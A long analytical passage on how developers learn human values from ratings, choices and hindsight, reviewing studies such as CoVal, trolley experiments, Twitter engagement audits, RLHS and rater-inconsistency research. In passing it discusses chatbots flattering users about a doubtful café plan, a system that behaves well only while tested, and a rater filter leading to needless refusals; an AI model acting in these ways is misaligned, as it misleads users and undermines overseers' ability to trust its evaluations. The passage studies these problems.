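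The team compared these rankings with OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Since the document doesn't rank answers, they had GPT-5 Thinking rank them according to the document's principles. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But OpenAI had already trained the model on data about people's preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the document.

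Researchers and a language model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because of risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as large-scale political manipulation. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI kept the authority and took evidence from the participants. The team didn't check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

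*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from the same participants that shows more about their reasons. Participants rated criteria for a good answer, such as citing evidence or staying neutral, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After the researchers removed unusable entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained. The full version keeps all of these criteria, including those that conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

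To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people, some of them new to the study, rank three answers to each of the selected prompts. One was the original participants' favourite answer, and the other two were a language model's rewrites of it. When the criteria scored one answer above another, an individual participant agreed a little over 60% of the time, and everyone's combined ranking agreed for about 75% of the pairs. Unlike an ordinary reward model's score, a CoVal score comes with a list of reasons that people can read and dispute.

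Much also depends on the method of combining answers. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Only the participant who wrote a new criterion rated it, while several people rated each one that the researchers supplied. A new criterion that its writer rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people gave an average rating of 5. There is no obvious reason to prefer this formula to many others, and Hitzig and colleagues invite people to try alternatives.

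Shortening the list of criteria involves a different kind of choice, about which ones to keep. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants approved of both leaving out religious commentary and explaining the Islamic context. The final list of four includes neither criterion, but it does include a request for simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter lists often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

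OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged individual answers without much time to think about how one principle might limit another. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to help people do this. Participants wrote instructions for how an AI assistant should answer a controversial or risky request after comparing four answers, and again after exploring the decisions that lead to different answers. They said this helped them see and understand those decisions. Only 15 people took part across this task and two others, but a method like this could bring an actual group's judgement a little closer to an informed one.

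### Who takes part and who decides

Someone who believes in idealised judgement might hope to do without all these participants. If a machine could accurately predict what a well-informed committee would decide, it could use the prediction as feedback without the committee having to meet.

One reply is that humans are by definition the source of information about human values, because a human value is one that humans hold. If nobody would endorse an AI system's decision, even with plenty of time, information and help, the decision isn't in line with human values, however clever the system is. People would also have to check the system's predictions, because their values change and the system might behave well only while it is being tested.

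This is a good argument against letting a machine write its own principles and ignore everyone who objects. But it doesn't show that people have to make every decision themselves, since they could check a sample of the predictions. It also leaves open whose endorsement counts when people disagree. People's endorsement under the best possible conditions is very close to the idealised judgement that nobody can observe, so a developer who accepts the argument still has to decide how much time, information and help is enough.

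Anyone who prefers an agreed process has to choose its rules before it begins. Suppose a developer invites the public to decide how blunt chatbots should be about doubtful business plans. A random sample would include few people who have lost their savings on a café, so the developer has to decide whether to invite more of them. Simple voting would give those who come little influence, whereas a method like PageRank might give them a lot. The developer could ask people to vote on the rules first, but that vote would also need rules.

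Defenders of agreed standards can reply that every political institution has this problem, and that people accept many institutions whose rules they didn't choose. An imperfect process can also lead to a better one, as when parliaments elected only by men gave women the vote. That is a reason to begin with a process that people can change later. But the women who campaigned for the vote had none themselves, so they had to persuade men that the process was unfair, and the men's agreement to the process could not show whether it was fair.

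## When conduct, judgement and later judgement disagree

People who help set a standard may disagree with themselves as well as with each other. The user with the café plan might say in a survey that advisers should be frank, give a thumbs-up to Answer A for praising the plan, put the money in, and wish two years later that someone had mentioned the rent. The developer has an opinion, a rating, a choice and a regret from the same person, and can't train a chatbot to satisfy them all.

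### One mouse or five

Psychologists have studied part of this problem by comparing what people say about a moral choice with what they do when they face it. Much of their research uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Nobody could stage this choice with human victims, so *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) used mice in place of the people.

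Each student in the experiment entered a laboratory with two cages wired to an electric shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation, and 66% said they would press it.

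The 192 students had also rated ten imaginary dilemmas a week or two earlier. Those who approved more of sacrificing one to save several doubted their decision about the mice less and felt less uncomfortable about it. But the researchers found no sign that these students were more likely to press the button. Among the 83, the same ratings did predict who would say yes. These results might suggest that moral opinions predict other opinions but not conduct.

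The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Two other psychologists, Evans and Brandt, tested whether the ratings predicted the imaginary choice better than the real one, and found no significant difference. The original researchers accepted this in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019), and said their study had been much too small for that comparison.

Later experiments did find a link between judgement and conduct. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive a painful shock or give it to a third person, and this time the shocks were real. Their answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted their choices, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) reports that people's answers to imaginary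 trolley problems predicted their choices four or five years later, when other participants' earnings were at stake. So people's answers to such dilemmas seem to predict what they will do, but only weakly.

*Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* makes the more basic objection that the mouse experiment compared what students did with what other students said they would do, without asking anyone whether pressing the button was right. People can wrongly predict their own behaviour without being wrong about morality. Colman, Gold and Pulford, who wrote the paper, also doubt that the students believed the experimenter. On average, the students said afterwards that they had been 55% sure no shocks would come. Only 12 were completely sure, and leaving them out didn't change the results. But for a student who half suspected a trick, the choice was still partly hypothetical.

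The gap can also go the other way. In an earlier experiment by the same critics, participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, lost a meal. Among those who only imagined the choice, 91% of British and 73% of Chinese participants said they would click. Among those whose clicks had real effects, only 80% and 49% clicked. Bostyn and Roets point out that the experiment had provided the extra meals, and that the children were thousands of miles away. These differences might explain the opposite result. Even so, a developer couldn't correct people's predictions by assuming they always understate, or always overstate, their willingness to harm one person to spare several.

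### Money against someone else's pain

The mouse experiment offered nobody a personal reward, but in *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), participants could keep more money by letting someone be hurt. Each participant received £20 and, in each of 20 rounds, could pay up to £1 to weaken or stop an electric shock to a person they had just met. They then watched that person's hand react on a video that they believed was live. At the end, they could multiply their remaining money by a random number from 1 to 10, so keeping all of it might earn them £200.

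The 20 people who made the choice with real money and real shocks kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people, who read a short description of the choice, said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep anything. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% expected people to keep less when the money and the shocks were real.

A second study makes it harder to conclude that people are simply more selfish than they claim. In one version, 15 people met the other person, felt a sample shock and made all 20 decisions, knowing that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people who had played for real, so the real money can't explain most of the gap, at least in these small groups.

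The choices people were offered may explain part of the difference. The short description asked whether they would spend the £20 to stop every shock or keep it and let the other person be shocked. In the full task, they could compromise. Someone who spent 40p a round would have made every shock milder and still kept £12, but the same person might have given up all £20 if the only alternative was to keep it all. The chance to compromise isn't the whole explanation, though, because people who made the 20 imaginary decisions without meeting anyone or feeling a shock kept less than those who had met someone and felt one.

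FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that when a description leaves out most of the situation, people fall back on the rule that they shouldn't hurt others. That would be a concern for ratings, since a rater comparing two answers about a café also sees very little of the situation. But a fuller description wouldn't necessarily reveal the rater's real values. The people who kept £12.52 might care about others less than people like to think. They might care a great deal but have found the money tempting, or they might have felt the sample shock and decided it wasn't so bad. If the first explanation is right, it would be better to learn values from conduct. If the second is right, it would be better to learn them from judgement, and if the third is right, from whoever has the most information. We can't determine from the amounts people kept which explanation is right, as we would expect from Armstrong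 and Mindermann's theorem.

### Two questions with two answers

Some apparent disagreements between judgement and conduct aren't real disagreements. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people considered 24 dilemmas. Some said whether an action was acceptable, and others said whether they would do it. Closeness to the potential victim affected what people said they would do more than what they said was acceptable.

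Suppose a woman thinks people should report a dishonest accountant, but predicts that she wouldn't report one who was her brother. She may be weak, or she may think sisters owe their brothers special loyalty. Either way, a chatbot has no brother to protect, so her view of what is acceptable seems a better guide to how it should behave than her prediction of what she would do.

Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defend imaginary dilemmas on similar grounds. Few people have to choose between victims, but many judge those who do, and researchers can study those judgements whether or not they predict conduct. Users also judge a chatbot's advice without having to give it. However, judgements about what someone else should do can also depend on whether the person judging is there. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* asked people whether somebody in a game show should press a button,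 and tested whether their answers depended on that person's role. When the game show was staged instead of described, the effect of the role reversed.

A later choice can also differ from an earlier one without correcting it. In the experiment with real shocks, participants saw the effects of their first decision, then faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third switched, mostly to share out the pain more fairly. Bostyn adds that knowing someone's first choice didn't help to predict their second. This is consistent with a third of them switching, because if 80% of people choose the single victim each time, regardless of what they did before, 32% will switch. A system that treated the second choice as the more considered one might infer that the participants regretted the first. More probably, they thought that someone who had already had a shock should be spared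 the next one.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies face this problem with far more data. They usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent on a post, which treats engagement as a revealed preference. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the posts Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose were also the ones people said they wanted.

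In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Someone who follows angry accounts will have angry tweets in the second set too, so any extra anger in the first set comes from the algorithm. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

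Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary), but they liked its political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed considerably more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when this algorithm chose their tweets.

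Engagement may still be some evidence of what people want. For tweets in general, the algorithm did about as well as showing the newest ones, or a little better. Engagement and stated preferences conflicted mainly over politics. Milli and colleagues know which tweets the algorithm expected people to engage with, but their comparison doesn't show whether a user who said no to a tweet would have lingered on it. The users were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

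Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the decrease in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. People's considered preferences apparently included not hearing from people they disagreed with. Tweets attacking the user's own side became rarer, while tweets attacking the other side remained about as common.

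The researchers reduced this effect by changing how they broke ties. When a user wanted two tweets equally, the researchers favoured the one without hostility towards a political group. This greatly reduced the hostility without showing users more of their own side. It worked because the researchers supplemented what users had said with their own judgement that such hostility is bad. The pool was also limited to about 20 tweets per user, half of them selected for engagement, so users may have had few civil tweets from political opponents to choose from.

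### Two selves with one account

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows mathematically how a company that only wants to help its users could increase engagement while making them worse off. The paper compares the company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

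The model treats each user as two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the site. Each item it still wants has an average value of *v*, but takes time the user could have spent on something else worth *W*. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability *p*, the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can object.

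A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. The second lasts until an item fails to grip the impulsive self. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs *W* and gives the reflective self nothing. On average, then:

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

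Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. The reflective self wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the company makes the items harder to resist.

| Chance that an item grips the impulsive self (*p*) | Average session length | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 items | 0 |
| 0.9 | The user stays away | 0 |

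The company can see how long sessions last but not how much the user benefits. As *p* rises, sessions get longer until the user's reflective self decides that visits aren't worth it and the user quits. Sessions are longest just before that point, when the user gains nothing from them.

If the company had instead made the items interesting for longer, by raising *q* to about 0.93 and leaving *p* at 0, sessions would also have lasted 15 items, but the benefit would have been 7.5. The company couldn't tell these two changes apart from session length alone. A developer whose users spend longer discussing their café plans has the same problem, since the chatbot may be helping them think or may just be pleasant to talk to.

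Gripping material can be good for the user, since items that are hard to put down are often more enjoyable too. If *v* in this example also rose by 0.4 times *p*, the user's benefit would peak at 6, when *p* is 0.5. But the company would get the longest sessions, of nearly 19 items, when *p* is about 0.9, where the benefit is again zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the reflective self should take priority when they count only its gains and losses as benefit. Someone could use the same equations to count the impulsive self's gains and losses instead, and conclude that the user's disapproval keeps interrupting a pleasant evening. The assumption is reasonable for many people who complain about their phones, but less obvious for someone who feels guilty whenever they enjoy themselves.

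The model suggests that some usage data deserve more trust than others. If people decide calmly whether to open a site but impulsively whether to stay, the decision to open it is better evidence of what they value than how long they stay. In practice, though, people also open apps on impulse. A company could learn more by asking a few users after a session whether it was worth their time, and by checking which kinds of material make long sessions good or bad.

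### Judging advice by what happened next

Even on reflection, people can approve of bad advice if they don't know it is bad. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for conversations where this may be a serious danger. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using methods meant to protect users' privacy. It looked for what it calls disempowerment, which includes cases where a conversation could distort the user's picture of reality, and distinguished the potential for disempowerment from signs that it had happened.

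Severe cases were rare. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had a severe potential for distorting reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Signs of actual disempowerment were less common than the potential for it. Software development made up about 40% of all use but carried minimal risk, while the riskiest subjects accounted for a smaller share. A developer who looked only at average ratings across all conversations could easily miss such a problem.

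Ratings given during such conversations are poor evidence that the advice was good, for the same reason that thanks from Kongsilp's simulated customers are. A chatbot might wrongly convince a user that their business partner is cheating them, and the user might thank it. If the user later learns the truth and reconciles with the partner without telling the chatbot, the developer still has only the thanks on record.

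Developers could delay ratings until people know what happened, but they can't wait two years to train on every answer about a café. *RLHS* (2025) instead proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators judge an answer only after seeing a simulation of what might happen if the user followed it. The system then trains on this later judgement rather than the first impression.

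Suppose ten evaluators compare the café answers and seven prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that matched this split would score A 0.85 higher than B. The evaluators then read that the user who got A opened the café, the rent doubled, and the user's savings were gone within 18 months. If eight of them now prefer B, a reward model that matched the new split would score B 1.39 higher than A, and training would push the chatbot towards candour.

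The researchers tested the method in simulations of three consulting tasks and in experiments with people. They report that it left users significantly better off than training on immediate feedback did, and still highly satisfied. This is encouraging because it suggests a chatbot can satisfy people without flattering them. The researchers also found some evidence that the benefits carried over to other tasks.

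The method depends on the simulation being right about what matters. If it leaves out the rent clause, evaluators will see a thriving café and approve of A with more confidence than before. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect, which are common in business. The simulation can show that the money would be gone, but not how much the user should mind.

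Luck can also mislead evaluators. If three in ten such cafés succeed, an evaluator who sees one of the successes may conclude that A was good advice. Real users have this problem too, and they only see the outcome of the choice they made. Someone who followed B and kept the money will never know whether their café would have succeeded. Simulation can do better by showing evaluators both choices, with successes and failures in realistic proportions.

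### Which record should count

A developer could trust conduct whenever it conflicts with judgement. This rule is sensible when people know their options, face the same choice often and have little reason to act against their own wishes. A person who keeps buying tea probably does prefer it to coffee, even if they say otherwise in a survey. Conduct is also useful for checking whether people are as generous as they say. But the rule works badly for phones and crisps, where people may act against their own wishes, and it is hard to apply to advice, because the adviser may have influenced what people do.

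Trusting reflection avoids some of the temptation and lets people say which of their habits they would rather not have. But people give up nothing by reflecting, so they can claim values they wouldn't act on, and thinking calmly about a plan doesn't reveal a clause they haven't read. The Twitter users' answers also show that reflective preferences can be narrow-minded.

Judgement after the outcome draws on the most facts, but it comes late and is swayed too much by luck. The person's values may also have changed by then, which is the problem Pettigrew tried to solve by assigning weights to past and future selves.

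For advice, the best starting point seems to be the reflective judgement of people who have seen the possible consequences of each option, weighted by likelihood. This keeps the main benefit of hindsight without rewarding advice that was merely lucky. Developers should then check conduct for signs that people don't mean what they say. But the reason for a disagreement should count for more than any general ranking of these sources. If people change their verdict after seeing relevant information, such as a lease, developers should use the informed verdict. If people repeatedly regret a habit, developers have a reason to give it less weight. When neither explanation fits, the person may want two incompatible things, and choosing one source over another won't settle which matters more.

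To find out how common each case is, researchers would have to follow the same people from choice to rating to outcome. Each experiment so far covers only part of this. The money study used different people for the imagined and the real choice, and the Twitter audit measured opinions only once.

Suppose a developer recruited 2,000 people who were about to make a decision whose result someone could check later, such as whether to lease a shop. Half would get an encouraging answer from a chatbot and half a blunt one. Both answers would mention the rent clause, because hiding it from anyone would be wrong. Including it would also make the experiment a better test of values, since the groups would differ in how hard the chatbot pressed them and not in what they knew. The researchers would record what people did and ask them to rate the advice the same day, a week later, and one and two years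 later. Outside raters would judge the same advice, but only half of them would know how things turned out, to show how much knowing the outcome influences their judgement.

| Result | What a developer could reasonably conclude |
|---|---|
| Ratings after a week match those after two years. | A calm second rating is nearly as good as hindsight and much cheaper. |
| Ratings fall only among people whose shops failed, and outside raters mark the same advice down when they know it failed. | Much of the later verdict is a reaction to the outcome, so it shouldn't simply replace the earlier one. |
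| Ratings of the encouraging answer fall even among people whose shops succeeded. | People came to see a fault in the advice itself, and the later rating should count for more. |
| Ratings are still changing after two years. | There may be no settled judgement to learn, and someone has to decide whose view to use. |

These conclusions still depend on assumptions about which verdicts deserve trust, since the study would produce only more choices and opinions. It would be most useful for ruling out explanations, for example by showing that people's regrets came from missing facts or bad luck.

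The researchers would also need the owners who did badly to stay in the study. If owners whose shops had closed were less willing to complete the final survey, the encouraging answer would look better than it was. The researchers would need to track down a random sample of the people who didn't reply, as with users who never press a feedback button, and perhaps pay them well to spend an hour talking about a painful experience.

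## What inconsistent and divided ratings show

Ratings can conflict even before anyone acts on the advice. Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers to the café question. Sixty choose Answer A, which praises the plan, and 40 choose Answer B, which points out the flaw. If they see the same answers again a week later, some will change their minds. A reward model trained on these votes would score A somewhat higher, but how a developer should use the votes depends on why the raters disagreed.

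### Four ways to get sixty votes

| Why the vote was 60 to 40 | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Mistakes: on a careful reading all 100 would choose A, but 40 misread an answer or clicked on the wrong one. | Treat A as the winner, and look for careless work. |
| Different values: 60 raters care more about encouragement and 40 care more about candour. | Keep the 60–40 split, and decide openly whose view to follow or whether to give different users different answers. |
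| Different understandings: 60 raters took "helpful" to mean supportive, and 40 took it to mean informative. | Make the question clearer and ask again. |
| No opinion: 20 raters prefer A, and the other 80 pick at random, 40 each way. | Discard the 80 random votes, and let raters decline to answer. |

The votes split the same way in every row, so counting them won't show what caused the split. Another thousand raters would probably divide the same way, and even a reward model that predicts a range of judgements would only reproduce the split.

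A developer that misjudges why raters disagree can train a chatbot the wrong way. If 40 people value candour and the developer treats their votes as mistakes, training will push the chatbot towards flattery they dislike. If 80 people clicked at random and the developer takes the result for a difference in values, it might build a blunter chatbot for a group that doesn't exist. Real ratings probably contain both random error and real differences in values.

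### Answers from people without an opinion

Survey researchers have spent sixty years studying non-attitudes, the answers people give to questions on which they have no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri and colleagues, applies their findings to ratings. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their two sets of answers were barely related on several issues. Many of them seemed to have no opinion on those issues. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically.

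Raters have even more reason to answer than poll respondents do, because answering is their job. Well-informed people, too, may never have considered the particular question.

Other people do form an opinion, but only when someone asks. Psychologists call this a *constructed preference*. In one classic finding, people chose one option over another but rated the second higher on a numerical scale. In another, people made different choices depending on whether the same odds were described as a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. One explanation is that people have several relevant thoughts and answer from whichever comes to mind. The same rater might sincerely prefer B one day after thinking of the lost savings, and A another day after thinking of a friend who ignored everyone's warnings and did well.

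Ghafouri and colleagues don't want developers to discard all inconsistent answers. If a rater would choose answer A 75% of the time, the rater has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. The problem is worse if the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which answer comes first, because the reward model may then learn about the rating form.

They sort ratings into four kinds:

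- A *non-attitude* carries no information about the rater's values. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* carries some information, but may not hold in another context. Developers should improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously.
- A *measurement artefact* reflects a failure of the rating process, such as a rater who misunderstood the scale or didn't read the answer. Developers should fix the task or screen the raters.
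- A *genuine preference* reflects what the rater values, though it may not be fully settled. Developers should train on it, and keep real differences between people.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling them apart by changing things that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the rating changes. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, or swap the order of the answers. The developer can also check whether a rater takes a coherent position across several items about the same value.

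These tests can't detect when a rater understands the question differently from how the developer intended it. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test.

### The same answer, rated twice

Few public collections of ratings include the same person's rating of the same answer more than once. One exception is PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbots from people of different cultures, which Kirk and others published in 2024. Participants scored the chatbots' replies during their conversations. Ghafouri and colleagues could compare ratings from 1,396 participants.

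They looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and found 136 among 683 candidates, or 20%. That figure is hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 pairs contained the same reply to the same prompt. In the rest, the participant may have thought one reply was better.

In the 44 pairs with the same prompt, reply and model, the two scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 of these pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artefacts and 1 (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference.

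One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which the researchers counted as a non-attitude. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and 54. The researchers counted this as a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. In one case they counted as an artefact, a chatbot merely repeated the user's words and received scores of 47 and 1.

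These examples show that a single score can mean very little, but they are weaker evidence that raters have no opinions about values. Ghafouri and colleagues called an inconsistent rating a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it. Greetings and thanks, which made up 18 of the 44 pairs, nearly had to end up in that group. Only four pairs involved ethical or political questions, and none of those counted as a non-attitude. A developer could avoid much of the problem by not asking people to rate small talk. The researchers also acknowledge that they classified only inconsistent ratings, so they can't say how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

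### The same request in different words

To see how rewording affects ratings, the researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers judged three of its seven pairs of similar requests to be equivalent. For these pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

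The largest difference was for two requests about running a nuclear reactor dangerously. One mentioned overriding controls and ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned maximising power and suppressing automatic shutdowns. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0. Nearly a quarter of raters scored the two requests more than 30 points apart. The average score was 80 for the first and 65 for the second.

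In the other four pairs, one request was meant to be worse than the other, but raters scored them in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 8% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat large differences between ratings of equivalent requests as a sign of constructed preferences, and wrong orderings as a sign of non-attitudes, but both may have other causes. A rater who knows nothing about reactors might think that maximising power is an ordinary engineering goal. This rater would have a firm opinion about nuclear accidents but not realise that the request could lead to one. More repetitions wouldn't help, but an explanation from an engineer might. The person who gave the cat stories 100 and 6 may have misread the scale. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which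 were worse, and the paper recommends that others check those decisions.

Carelessness probably explains some but not all of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items.

### Whom a filter would remove

Leaving out inconsistent raters can change which requests are judged harmful. It would be an easy improvement if their ratings carried no information. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect on verdicts in PluriHarms. They divided the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five people to judge each request, and counted a request as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests.

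The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. The paper's abstract wrongly presents this gap as the change that filtering produces. If both halves rated the same number of requests, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The 18.6% is also difficult to check because the paper's more detailed account doesn't give the total number of requests. It lists 17 changed verdicts when the five people came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Some verdicts were presumably close enough to change whichever raters the researchers dropped. To show that inconsistency was responsible, they would need to compare their filter with one that removes half the raters at random.

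More seriously, the filter may also remove people with unusual but real views. To check consistency without using repeated items, the researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by how much scores picked at random from the same person's ratings would vary, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

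Suppose a theme contains two requests about choosing a good lock and three about picking someone else's lock. One rater thinks only the lock-picking requests are harmful and gives scores of 5, 5, 85, 85 and 85, which have a variance of 1,536. Another considers the whole subject dangerous and gives 80, 80, 85, 85 and 85, which have a variance of 6. If random picks from either person's ratings had a variance of 1,200, the first rater's ratio would be about 1.3 and the second's 0.005, so the filter would remove the first rater, who read the requests more closely.

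That could help explain why the less consistent raters were more lenient. Some may have been clicking carelessly, while others may have accepted harmless requests on alarming subjects. The ratio doesn't separate these two groups, so a developer who used it to filter raters might discard the people who objected to needless refusals and end up with a chatbot that refuses more often.

The filter doesn't seem to affect any obvious social group more than others, since age, ethnicity, politics and several psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters. But people can hold a minority view without belonging to a minority that a questionnaire records. In the researchers' statistical model, consistency also varied much more between themes (variance 0.036) than between raters (0.008). If the subject matters more than the person, developers should first improve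 the questions on difficult subjects.

Filtering raters by their consistency on repeated items would be less likely to exclude people with unusual views. A rater who thinks chatbots should be rude to everyone, and always rates rude answers higher, would pass. The filter would still penalise people who are torn about a hard question, so giving their ratings less weight seems better than deleting them. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether any of this improves reward models.

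### When raters overrule the principles

Written principles don't settle every disagreement between raters, because the principles can conflict. If one favours accuracy and another favours reassurance, someone still has to decide which response is better. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares raters to judges, who also have to apply general principles that conflict or don't cover the case. The paper calls the freedom this gives raters *discretion*.

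To measure it, they took public ratings from Anthropic's 2022 project and a similar collection called PKU-SafeRLHF. They had GPT-4o judge each pair of answers against 21 principles, one at a time. For about 80–85% of pairs, either the principles that applied all favoured the same answer or no principle favoured either answer. The principles conflicted for the other 15–20%. When the principles conflicted or didn't apply, the raters' choice decided which answer counted as better.

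Raters also went against the principles when the principles didn't conflict, in 28.9% of such cases in Anthropic's harmlessness ratings and 14.4% in the PKU ratings. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The researchers picked the 21 principles, and the raters never saw them. One principle favouring an answer was enough for a "consensus" if the other 20 were neutral, so a rater could go against it by caring about something missing from the list. GPT-4o also judged which answer each principle favoured. Its own choices between answers went against the principles in less than 1% of cases, which mostly shows that it agrees with itself. The raters' 28.9% could include slips, different values, different understandings of the principles and random clicks.

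Conflicts between principles are more informative, because they show which ones raters put first. In the harmlessness ratings, raters usually sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and against being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. That makes sense for people looking for harm. They didn't side with any principle every time, so nobody could have predicted their decisions from the list of principles alone.

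Two reward models that the researchers trained on these ratings copied the raters' priorities fairly well, ordering 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently. Two language models trained with those reward models ordered 71% and 44% of the pairs differently, slightly worse than before the training. The researchers measured the language models' priorities by asking them which answer was better. Small models may be bad at such comparisons, so their priorities when they write answers could be closer to the raters' than these results suggest.

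Unlike raters, judges normally have to explain their decisions, and higher courts can overturn them. When a rater prefers an answer that praises a plan for a café, the click is usually the only record of that choice.

### Keeping the disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how the treatment of disagreement among raters affects the finished model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a model without safety training, so that some would be offensive. Each answer had about three raters on average, and they gave different scores about 85% of the time.

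Some differences followed social groups. By the researchers' estimates, men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The groups may have different values or understand "emotionally aware" differently. Raters also disagreed considerably within every group the researchers checked. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. Knowing a rater's gender or politics would therefore be a poor substitute for asking for their ratings.

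The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers.

| How the training data handled disagreement | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Used the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Used the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
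| Used only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. They are probably right, but averaging, which also reduces the ratings to one number, did about as well as keeping them all. If three people rate an answer's toxicity 2, 2 and 5 out of 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3. The average takes some account of the strong objection without recording that anyone disagreed. Using only unanimous ratings may have done badly partly because there were so few. If all the raters agreed about 15% of the time, only about 260 of the 1,761 answers would remain.

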